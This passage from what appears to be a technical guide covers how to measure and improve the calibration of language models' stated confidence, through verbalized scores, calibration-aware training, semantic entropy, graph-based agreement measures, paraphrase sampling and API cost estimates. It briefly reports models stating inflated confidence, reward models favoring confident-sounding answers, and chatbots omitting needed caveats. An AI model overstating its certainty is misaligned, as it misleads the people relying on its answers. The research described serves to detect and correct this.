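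The distribution mainly improves calibration by lowering inflated confidence scores, and is only slightly better at identifying wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions, it also improved the ranking, raising AUROC from 0.648 to 0.760. The "none of the above" option matters most for weaker models. Removing it raised ECE on the open questions from 0.100 to 0.126 for GPT-4.1, and from 0.331 to 0.501 for a small Qwen model. Rescaling the numbers in software afterwards is a poor substitute on open questions, where it cut GPT-4.1's AUROC to 0.674.

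For calculations, asking for a single number is safer than asking for a distribution. The distribution did worse on olympiad mathematics, where a chain of reasoning leads to one result and the model has few alternative answers to list. The small Qwen model's accuracy was 0.734 with a single number and 0.670 with a distribution, and its AUROC was 0.741 and 0.653 respectively.

Some replies will contain no usable number in any format. Dropping them can make a model that refuses the hardest questions look better than it is, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*. They counted each unreadable reply to a four-option question as a random guess with 25% confidence. Developers should choose such a rule before looking at any results.

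### Reading hedging words

Models can hedge without a special prompt, so developers can also score hedging language in saved answers. Converting the words into numbers is harder. According to Wang and Zhang, developers can use values people have assigned to each phrase, learn values from a small set of graded answers, or ask another language model to interpret the phrase in context. Graded answers tie a phrase to accuracy most directly. If 70 of 100 answers containing "I believe" were right, the phrase indicates a confidence of about 0.70 for that model and that kind of question.

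*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tests how models interpret expressions of probability. It presents them with eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", asks for a number from 0 to 100 for each, and compares the numbers with human norms. A close match would show that models and people understand "likely" in the same way, but not how often the answers that a model calls likely are right.

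A fixed list makes phrases easier to compare. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, offered models seven levels from "very low" to "very high" and spaced them evenly from 0 to 1. "High" then counts as 0.83, however often the model is right when it uses the word. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) includes a more expressive prompt that asks for the two parameters of a beta distribution, a curve over all probabilities from 0 to 1. Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20) both have a mean of 0.8, but the second is much narrower.

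An unhedged answer is weak evidence that a model is highly confident. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that several models gave a single answer where the rules differ between the four nations of the UK, and left out the caveat that an accurate answer needs.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

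Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) introduced verbalized probability in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. They trained GPT-3 to follow an arithmetic answer with a confidence such as "61%" or "medium". *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) showed that a prompt could elicit confidence from chat models without this training, and that the stated numbers were better calibrated than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that the numbers were often too high, although more capable models tended to do better.

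Results from 2026 vary widely between models. ConfidenceBench put 200 private four-option questions to 15 models. Some were impossible to answer without having been there, such as what color a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367.

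Random guessing is a weak baseline for an accurate model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so stating 83% confidence every time would have scored about 0.143. A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, got only 70.5% right but scored 0.105. Stating 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208. The volunteer's Brier score is almost equal to the model's, but it is a much larger improvement over stating the same confidence every time, which suggests that the volunteer was much better at recognizing which answers to doubt.

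Sánchez (2026) tested newer models in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. The models searched a folder of synthetic financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times each. The folder held only the relevant documents in one condition and also included many irrelevant ones in the other. The averages below are calculated from the published results for each confidence band.

| Model and folder | Mean stated confidence | Answers right |
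|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full folder | 97.7% | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5, relevant documents only | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, full folder | 88.2% | 80.5% |

With only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of 90% or higher. Recalibration could close the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, but ranking the answers would still depend on small differences within that range. Lower ratings were rare but useful. With the full folder, the model rated five answers below 90%, and only one of them was right. Fable 5 used more of the scale, and its ratings were closer to its true accuracy. The test is small. Its automatic grader also rejected some correct answers over details such as date formats, so the real gaps are probably somewhat smaller.

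Forecasts of future success can be much further off. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose open conjectures in geometry that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its mean forecast for the 87 valid problems was 62%, but it solved nine of them, or 10%. The forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems. Their AUROC was 0.714, though this is imprecise with so few successes, and the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75% included four of the nine successes. Part of the overconfidence comes from the design, because choosing problems with high forecasts tends to select ones where the model has overestimated its chances. The model also made these forecasts before attempting the problems, so it had no answer to assess. Neither study covers GPT-6 Astra, so anyone who uses that model should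 compare its stated confidence with its accuracy on their own questions.

Calibration is also poor on very hard questions with known answers. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranks models on 2,500 expert-level questions and asks them to state their confidence in each answer. It measures root-mean-square calibration error, which gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than ECE does. The most accurate model gets 54.8% right and has a calibration error of 39 percentage points. The errors range from 20 points for the second-place model to 89 for two of the weakest. The exam's designers accepted only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly, so these figures are a poor guide to calibration in everyday use.

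### Why the number can mislead

How overconfident a model is depends on how difficult the question is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of answers right. To vary only the difficulty, the researchers asked the models to guess a person's age at death, given their sex and an age they had already reached, and to state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. The true probabilities came from official life tables. For a margin of one year, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, when the true figure was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, when the true figure was 92.0%.

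The stated confidence changed in the right direction, but by too little. The same model can be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so a correction learned on easy questions will make the wrong adjustment on hard ones.

Stated numbers also bunch at round values. In the same life-expectancy test, 91.4% of the numbers from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. If every whole number were equally common, about 20% would be multiples of 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 18%, showed no sign of rounding. Small chat models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). If a model gives 60 out of 100 answers a confidence of 95%, the score doesn't help a reviewer choose which of those 60 to check.

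Some of the overconfidence comes from post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions, using token probabilities to measure confidence. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but also raised ECE by 13.1 points. The chat format added another 2.7 points to ECE. A likely cause is the reward model, which learns from human preferences to score answers during post-training, and whose scores can train the language model to sound confident. Leng, Huang and colleagues found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025) that reward models often favor confident answers whether or not they are correct.

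Stated percentages also became less well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had each model rate all four options of a question separately. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, ECE was 0.40 in the base version and 0.68 in the chat version. Since only one option in four is right, a model that stated 93% for every option would also have an ECE of about 0.68.

A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. When the prompt presented an option as the model's own reply, the stated percentage was on average 18 points higher than when the same option appeared in the user's message. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for the largest Llama model to 35 for the larger Qwen3. When models used phrases instead of percentages, the average difference was 27 points.

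The researchers therefore suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's text when asking for a confidence, which is easy to do in a second call. This lowered ECE in their tests, but three quarters of the options were wrong, so anything that reduced confidence would have lowered it. The benefit may be smaller for answers that a model has chosen itself, since most of those are right.

A model's stated confidence depends heavily on the prompt's wording, so scores from two different prompts are not comparable, and developers should keep the prompt fixed once they have tested it. Averaging the score over several samples can reduce the variation. SteerConf adds further prompts, and DiNCo adds rival answers. All three methods need extra calls to the model.

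Evidence suggests that models contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside models, in a direction almost unrelated to the one for stated confidence (the cosine between the two was below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no overlap). API users can't read this internal signal, but developers can try to train a model to state a confidence closer to it.

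### Training models to state calibrated confidence

One approach is to reward a model for calibration as well as for correct answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use

$$r = y - (c - y)^2,$$

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The subtracted term is the answer's Brier score, so the expected reward is highest when c equals the true probability p, and it is then p². At p = 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 0.9 earns only 0.27. The reward still rises with accuracy, so the model gains nothing by choosing a bad answer and admitting that it is bad.

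This kind of training can reinforce only the numbers that the model generates. A model that nearly always states 95% rarely generates 40%, so it has few chances to learn when 40% would get a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this problem and proposes CalibSFT, which uses fine-tuning to change how the model tends to state confidence before the reward-based training begins.

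What models learn from calibration training is a separate question. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated it in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* by training 10 open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The procedure had four steps:

1. Record the probability that the original model gives to the correct option. This is its accuracy on the question.
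2. Add a LoRA adapter and a probe, a small component that turns the network's internal activations into a single number.
3. Train both to predict the recorded accuracy before the model answers.
4. Test them on topics that were absent from training.

Before training, the confidence that models stated in words was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the probe's prediction had a correlation of 0.73 on the new topics. To find out what the probe had learned, the researchers compared its predictions with accuracy and also with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's answers are:

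$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}.$$

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts all of it on one option, whether or not that option is correct. A model that gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01.

On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, one Qwen model's trained confidence correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medicine, where the test topics were further from the training topics, it correlated 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model gave high confidence on many medical questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Models whose confidence had come to track accuracy on arithmetic also went back to tracking consistency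 on science or medical questions. Across all 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer confidence came to consistency.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns to gauge how concentrated its own answers are, which works on any subject, and also learns how well it has done on familiar kinds of question, which doesn't carry over to others. The evidence comes from small models that answered without reasoning. A probe produced the trained confidence, and the adapted models could no longer answer questions, so a large model that learns to write its confidence in words might behave differently.

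The result makes the choice of training questions important for developers. Suppose a company trains a support model on graded questions about billing and later uses it for questions about tax. The model's confidence may reflect how often it has been right about billing, but for tax questions it will probably reflect how concentrated the model's answers are. If the model has firmly learned an outdated tax rate, its confidence in that rate will be high. The company needs graded tax questions to correct this.

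Even without them, the training is somewhat useful, because a developer can learn from a single pass roughly what would otherwise require sampling many answers.

The results are also a reason to test such a model on whole topics held out of training, as Yax and colleagues did. If the developer instead splits questions at random, the test set will contain questions similar to the training questions, and calibration will look better than it will be on new subjects. It also helps to report confidence separately for questions where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, because accuracy and consistency differ most on these questions and an average over all questions can hide the failure.

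## Sampling several answers and measuring their agreement

Repeated sampling estimates how concentrated a model's answers are by asking the same question several times and comparing the replies. It needs only text outputs and doesn't rely on the model's stated confidence. Its main drawback is that k answers cost about k times as much as one.

Lin and colleagues break the procedure into three steps:

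1. Send the same prompt k times, each time as a new conversation, so that no earlier answer can influence a later one.
2. Compare the answers with one another to find which mean the same.
3. Turn the comparisons into an uncertainty score for the question or a confidence score for one answer.

Suppose ten requests about the patent return six answers that mean 1998, three that mean 1997 and one that means 1999. Some will be full sentences and others just a year, so software has to group the answers that agree before counting them.

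The application also must not reuse the model's earlier replies. If it returns a saved answer when the question is repeated, all ten answers will agree, even if new ones would have differed.

### Deciding which answers mean the same

Ordinary code can usually compare answers that are numbers, dates or multiple-choice options. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) extracts the final answer from each reply and puts it in a standard form, so that 26 and 26.00 count as equal. A developer could extract the year from replies to the patent question in the same way.

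Agreement is harder to measure when the answers are free text. The simplest measure of similarity, the Jaccard index, divides the number of words two answers share by the number of different words they contain between them. "The patent expired in 1998" and "The patent expired in 1997" share four words out of six, which gives 0.67. "The patent expired in 1998" and "1998" share one word out of five, which gives 0.2. The index therefore rates the contradictory pair as more similar than the pair that agrees. It also ignores word order and handles negation poorly.

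Embeddings handle paraphrase better. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and software compares the vectors' directions. However, the two sentences about the patent have the same subject and verb and almost the same wording, so their vectors are likely to point in nearly the same direction. A wrong name in an otherwise identical sentence causes the same problem. Wang and Zhang warn that similar responses can still differ in crucial details.

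Natural language inference (NLI) is better suited to the task. An NLI model reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (a neutral pair). Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other. Both directions matter, as these examples show:

| Answer A | Answer B | A entails B | B entails A | Same group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
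| The patent expired in 1998 | 1998 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1998 | 1997 | No | No | No |
| 12 May 1998 | 1998 | Yes | No | No |

The NLI model's input must include the question as well as the answers, because "1998" on its own entails nothing about a patent. The NLI model can be much smaller than the model that answers, because it can compare the answers without information about when the patent expired.

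In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tried judging entailment with both DeBERTa-large, a dedicated NLI model, and prompted general language models. They chose GPT-3.5, whose judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

The last row of the table shows a common failure. If two of the six answers for 1998 give the full date, two-way entailment splits the group into four and two. The measured uncertainty then rises, although the model's uncertainty about the year is unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues found this with a question about the launch of a British digital television service, where some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. Asking for the year alone, or extracting it before comparing the answers, avoids the problem.

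Lin and colleagues use a looser rule, merging two answers if entailment is more probable than contradiction in both directions, however probable "neutral" is. This rule more readily merges answers when one adds detail to the other, but it may also merge answers that have little to do with each other. Before relying on either rule, a developer should read a few dozen of the groups it produces.

### Summarizing the spread

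Self-consistency is the share of sampled answers that agree with a given answer, and it can serve directly as a confidence score. In the example, it is 0.6 for 1998, 0.3 for 1997 and 0.1 for 1999.

Semantic entropy gives one uncertainty score for the question. Its original form adds up the token probabilities of the answers in each group. The discrete form, which suits black-box access, uses only the counts:

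$$U_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{k}\log\frac{n_g}{k}.$$

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g. Groups of 6, 3 and 1 give 0.898 nats. Without grouping, ten differently worded answers would give the maximum for ten samples, ln 10 or 2.303 nats, even if they all gave the same year.

Both measures force each pair of answers to be either the same or different. The graph measures of Lin and colleagues allow partial agreement. They treat each answer as a point and connect every pair with a similarity w between 0 and 1, usually the probability of entailment averaged over the two directions. The degree of an answer is the sum of its similarities to all k answers, including itself. Dividing by k gives a confidence score for that answer. The corresponding uncertainty score is

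$$U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}.$$

If the three groups are perfectly separate, the similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. The similarities then add up to 6² + 3² + 1² = 46, and the degree measure is 1 − 46/100 = 0.54. This is the chance that two answers picked at random from the ten disagree, if the same answer can be picked twice. The confidence scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same as self-consistency gives.

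The difference appears when answers agree only partly. If two of the answers for 1998 give a full date, strict grouping raises semantic entropy from 0.898 to 1.280 nats and cuts the self-consistency of "1998" from 0.6 to 0.4. A full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so their averaged similarity is about 0.5. The degree measure therefore rises from 0.54 to only 0.62, compared with 0.70 under strict grouping.

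The eigenvalue measure is a continuous version of counting the groups. It starts from the normalized graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the answers are connected:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}, \qquad U_{\text{EigV}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\max(0,\,1-\lambda_i).$$

W is the matrix of similarities, D is the diagonal matrix of degrees, and the λ are the eigenvalues of L. A perfectly separate group contributes one eigenvalue of 0, and its other eigenvalues are 1. The example therefore has three eigenvalues of 0 and seven of 1, so the measure is 3. For two answers with similarity w, the measure is 1 + (1 − w)/(1 + w), which falls from 2 for unrelated answers to 1.33 at w = 0.5 and 1 for identical answers.

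These measures can rank the same questions differently. The table assumes perfectly separate groups.

| Sizes of the groups | Self-consistency of the largest | Semantic entropy (nats) | Degree measure | Eigenvalue measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.639 | 0.34 | 3 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.898 | 0.54 | 3 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.228 | 0.60 | 5 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 2 |

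Entropy is a poor basis for deciding whether to show the leading answer. An even split between two answers has lower entropy than the patent example, even though its leading answer has less support. The eigenvalue measure gives the same value to groups of 8, 1 and 1 answers as to groups of 6, 3 and 1, because it doesn't depend on group sizes when the groups are separate.

A developer should count refusals separately before calculating any of these scores, because ten replies of "I don't know" form one group with zero entropy, the same score as ten matching answers.

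### SelfCheckGPT and kernel language entropy

SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method, checks an answer the user already has against the samples. As Wang and Zhang describe the NLI version, it averages the probabilities that each sample contradicts a given sentence in the answer. If the NLI model judges perfectly, an answer of 1998 scores 0.4 because four of the ten samples contradict it, and an answer of 1999 scores 0.9 because nine do.

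This takes only k comparisons per sentence, because the samples are never compared with one another. It also scores each sentence separately, which is useful for longer texts. A weakness is that the formula leaves out the neutral category. A sample that never mentions the expiry date still gets a contradiction probability, based only on the NLI model's relative scores for entailment and contradiction.

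Kernel language entropy keeps all the pairwise comparisons but, unlike semantic entropy, never assigns answers to groups. In the version that Wang and Zhang evaluate, entailment counts as full support and neutral as half. With S as the matrix of support values, averaged over the two directions, and D as its row sums, the method computes

$$K = \exp\bigl(-t(D - S)\bigr),$$

rescales K so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, and takes the entropy of those eigenvalues. A full date and its year have a support of 0.75, so the method treats them as close relatives, where two-way entailment would put them in different groups.

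The setting t controls how far similarity spreads from one answer to its neighbors. At t = 0 every answer counts as separate, so ten answers always give an entropy of 2.303 nats. For the three separate groups, the entropy is about 1.06 at t = 1 and approaches the semantic entropy of 0.898 as t grows. But an NLI model rarely gives a support of exactly zero, and with even slight links between the groups, increasing t would eventually merge them all and bring the entropy down to zero. A developer therefore has to choose t on test questions and then keep it fixed. For short factual answers the groups are usually clear, so the extra detail is unlikely to justify this effort.

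### What the experiments found

The best-known evidence for semantic entropy is a 2024 *Nature* study by Farquhar and colleagues. They looked for confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

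The main experiment covered six open-weight models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five sets of questions (trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics). For each of 400 test questions per set, the researchers sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 to calculate the entropy. They sampled one more at a temperature of 0.1 and marked it right or wrong. The table shows the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

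| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, with its other samples and some graded examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the answers without grouping | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

The rise from 0.691 to 0.790 comes from grouping answers by meaning, since both entropies use the same samples. The main version of semantic entropy also used token probabilities, but the discrete version performed about as well without them, which matters most to users whose API doesn't provide them. Results were stable across model families and sizes, at 0.78 to 0.81. However, the models date from 2023, and the researchers withheld the source passages supplied with some questions because accuracy would otherwise have been too high to study errors. The figures therefore indicate how well the method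 works on hard questions, and it still needs to be tested on newer models.

The models Lin and colleagues tested included GPT-3.5, which was a black box in practice. They sampled 20 answers per question and evaluated the uncertainty estimates by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. This area is the accuracy of the remaining answers, averaged over all rejection rates, when the most uncertain questions are rejected first. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 in percent.

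| Basis for rejecting questions | TriviaQA | CoQA (questions about a passage) | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 87.4 | 79.8 | 62.7 |
| Number of groups | 93.2 | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| Average overlap in wording | 94.7 | 86.6 | 73.4 |
| Eigenvalue measure with entailment | 95.2 | 88.8 | 75.2 |
| Perfect knowledge of the model's accuracy on each question | 99.1 | 97.5 | 90.7 |

The eigenvalue measure achieves 45% to 66% of the improvement that perfect knowledge would bring. Overlap in wording achieves 38% to 62% and needs no NLI model, so it is a reasonable first attempt for a quick result. Counting the groups is much less reliable and hardly helps on CoQA.

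The way of measuring similarity mattered more than the choice between the degree and eigenvalue measures. Measuring similarity by entailment worked better than measuring it by the absence of contradiction. Asked why a plague in ancient Athens was so devastating, a model produced answers such as "There's no cure" and "a large flock of birds". The answers were mostly poor but didn't contradict each other, so a measure based on contradiction indicated low uncertainty.

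The lack of token probabilities did little harm here either. On TriviaQA, the degree measure scored 85.3 for the first LLaMA model, compared with 79.2 for the version of semantic entropy that uses token probabilities. For Llama 2, the degree measure scored slightly lower than semantic entropy, at 93.1 compared with 94.0. With LLaMA on TriviaQA, sampling three answers per question greatly improved accuracy after rejection, and further samples added less.

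Arana and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on 130 prompts, sampling five answers to each at a temperature of 0.7. The entropy of the extracted answers had an AUROC of 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o mini, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.64 for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.51 to 0.77, because that model made few errors.

They conclude that grouping by meaning adds no measurable benefit on structured answers. Their method nearly guarantees this result, because their version of semantic entropy grouped answers by exact match after the same normalization. The study supports using plain code for numbers and options, but it is not evidence against using NLI for free text.

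Their best result, an AUROC of 0.963, also needs careful interpretation. It comes from 30 prompts with formal requirements, such as a list in a certain format, and the "answer" extracted from each reply was whether it met the requirement. A developer who can run that check doesn't need an uncertainty score. AUROC was 0.68 on mathematics questions and 0.66 on multiple-choice questions.

Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty the spread of answers represents. Arana and colleagues link it to epistemic uncertainty, while Wang and Zhang write that sampling from an unchanged prompt focuses more on aleatoric uncertainty. Spread alone can't separate the two, so neither label is reliable, but rewording the prompt can give some further evidence.

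### How little a few samples prove

Unanimous answers look more convincing than they are. Let q be the probability that the model gives some answer other than 1998. The chance that k independent samples all give 1998 is (1 − q)^k. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on q after k unanimous answers:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}.$$

| Number of samples, k | Upper bound on q if all agree | Chance of never seeing an answer that has a probability of 10% |
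|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 73% |
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% |

Five matching answers are therefore compatible with a model that would give a different answer almost half the time. It takes 59 to bring the bound down to 5%. (The formula assumes that the user named 1998 before sampling. Taking the answer from the samples lowers the assurance for k = 5 from 95% to about 93%, and hardly matters for k = 10 or more.)

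The bound applies only to what the model would answer, not to whether the answer is correct. If the model has learned the wrong year, all 59 of its answers can still agree.

Estimates are also imprecise when the sampled answers disagree. If six of ten answers agree, the self-consistency is 0.6, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the underlying probability runs from 26% to 88%. If three possible answers had true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, ten samples would split exactly 6, 3 and 1 only about one time in ten. Entropy estimated from a small sample also tends to be too low, because rare answers are often missing. With these probabilities and ten samples, it is too low by about 0.1 nats on average.

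The experiments show that scores from five or ten samples can still rank a large set of questions usefully. Errors in individual scores partly average out across the set, but a score is much weaker evidence about a single question. Scores from different numbers of samples are not comparable, so a developer should keep k the same after setting a threshold.

### What sampling costs

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* gives launch prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. With 1,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, one answer costs

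$$1{,}000 \times \frac{\$2}{10^6} + 1{,}500 \times \frac{\$10}{10^6} = \$0.002 + \$0.015 = \$0.017.$$

Ten answers cost $0.17, and the 59 needed for a bound of 5% cost about $1. Sampling ten answers instead of one for each of 10,000 questions would raise the bill from $170 to $1,700. Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026) gives the same prices for GPT-6.2 Sol, which followed on November 17. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results with fewer output tokens, which would make each sample somewhat cheaper.

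Output makes up most of the cost. A reasoning model can write hundreds or thousands of hidden tokens before a one-line answer, and providers usually charge for them as output. Willison gave GPT-6.2 Sol the same drawing task at three levels of reasoning effort, and it cost 2.41 cents at "high", 6.74 at "xhigh" and 13.69 at "max". Ten samples would cost $0.24 at "high" and $1.37 at "max". Sampling at a lower effort than the application uses would save money, but the spread of answers would then reflect the lower setting rather than the one the application uses.

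Prompt caching lowers only the cost of input. The provider stores its processed version of the prompt and reuses it, but still samples each answer afresh, so the spread remains valid. OpenAI charges $2.50 per million tokens to store a prompt for GPT-6.1 Sol and $0.10 per million to reuse it. In the example, the input for ten answers would fall from $0.02 to about $0.003, and the total from $0.17 to $0.153, if the prompt is long enough to qualify for caching. The saving is much larger when the question comes with a long document: with a prompt of 50,000 tokens, the total for ten answers would fall from $1.15 to $0.32. The application should wait until the provider has processed the prompt for the first request before sending the others, so that they can reuse it.

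OpenAI charges less for requests that can wait. For GPT-6.2 Sol, the discount is 30% if the user accepts completion within two hours and 40% for eight hours, which lowers the price of the ten answers to about $0.12 and $0.10 respectively. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists batch processing at half the standard rate for many earlier models.

Comparing the answers costs less than generating them. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes 90 checks. If each check uses about 200 input tokens, the input for all 90 costs around $0.002 with GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's Decisions API accepts up to 400 questions per request, so all 90 could fit in one. A small NLI model running on the developer's own machine has no per-token charge.

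The number of pairs grows quickly, to 190 for 20 answers, but semantic entropy doesn't need them all. Farquhar and colleagues compare each new answer with only one member of each existing group. For groups of 6, 3 and 1, this takes between 12 and 22 comparisons, depending on the order of the answers, while the graph measures need all 45 pairs. The shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. An NLI model's judgments don't always follow that rule, so borderline answers can end up in different groups if the order changes.

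### Fixed temperatures and adaptive stopping

A fixed temperature of 1 doesn't seriously hinder sampling. Farquhar and colleagues also sampled at that temperature, with limits on unlikely tokens, and found that the details of the sampling scheme mattered little. They generated a separate answer at low temperature, which a user with a fixed temperature can't do, but the user can return an answer from the largest group instead.

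The temperature affects the scores. If each year were a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would change the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the entropy from 0.898 to 0.59 nats, even though the model is the same. A threshold chosen at one temperature therefore doesn't carry over to another. At a temperature of 0, the answers may all be identical, in which case the method gives no information.

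Adaptive stopping reduces the number of samples by drawing one answer at a time and stopping once there is enough evidence. Stopping as soon as the first three answers agree is risky. With the probabilities in the patent example, the first three agree 24% of the time, and the question would then look settled.

A safer rule is to stop sampling only when further samples can't change the decision. Suppose an application shows an answer only if at least nine of ten samples agree. Once two samples differ from the leading answer, no answer can reach nine, so the application can stop and send the question to a reviewer. The patent question then needs only 5.4 samples on average instead of ten, which cuts its cost from $0.17 to about $0.09. The saving comes mostly from uncertain questions, because a question that always gets the same answer still needs nine samples. Collecting those nine one after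 another also takes longer than sending ten requests at once.

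## Varying the prompt, adding other models and combining signals

Sampling more answers to the same prompt can't expose an error that the model makes every time, such as a wrong year that it has learned or that the question's wording triggers. An API user can also change the prompt or the model, which may expose such errors.

### Rephrasing the question

Rewording a question can reveal a model's uncertainty, as an example in *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows. Asked whether Jay-Z would reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar, GPT-3 wrongly answered no with a probability of 92%, so more samples of the original question would mostly have repeated the mistake. But four paraphrases produced two yeses and two noes, each with a probability of at least 83%.

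SPUQ, short for sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification, works as follows:

1. Ask a language model for k paraphrases of the question, in one request.
2. Send the original question and each paraphrase once, at a raised temperature if the API allows it.
3. Measure how similar the answer to the original is to each of the other answers.
4. Average the similarities, giving more weight to paraphrases that stay close to the original.

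$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

Here y₀ is the answer to the original question, y_i the answer to paraphrase i, s their similarity from 0 to 1, and w_i the similarity between the two questions. With equal weights, the Jay-Z answer gets a confidence of 2/4, or 0.5. The weights reduce the effect of a paraphrase that changes the question's meaning. For example, a patent can lapse early over unpaid fees, so the right answer to the paraphrase "When did the patent lapse?" may be a different year. Developers should read a sample of the paraphrases before relying on them.

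Gao and colleagues also tried adding meaningless characters, such as extra question marks, and changing the system message (the standing instruction that precedes the user's text). Paraphrasing gave the best calibration in more than half of their tests. Across five models from the GPT and PaLM families and four sets of questions, SPUQ cut ECE by 30% to 70%, and by half on average. The gains leveled off at about five paraphrases. The method needs labeled examples only to choose its settings, and the researchers used 30.

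These gains are partly due to how overconfident the models were. Making an overconfident model's answers more varied lowers ECE, and raising the temperature does this without adding any information about the question. But in most cases SPUQ's confidence also correlated better with accuracy, which uniformly reducing confidence would not achieve.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Mapping from Meaning* by keeping the number of samples fixed. They put 1,000 questions from each of two datasets to GPT-3.5 and measured the spread of the answers by the variance of their embeddings. The table gives AUROC for detecting errors.

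| Samples of each question | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, 6 times | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| Six wordings, once each | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| One wording, 12 times | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| Six wordings, twice each | 0.864 | 0.720 |

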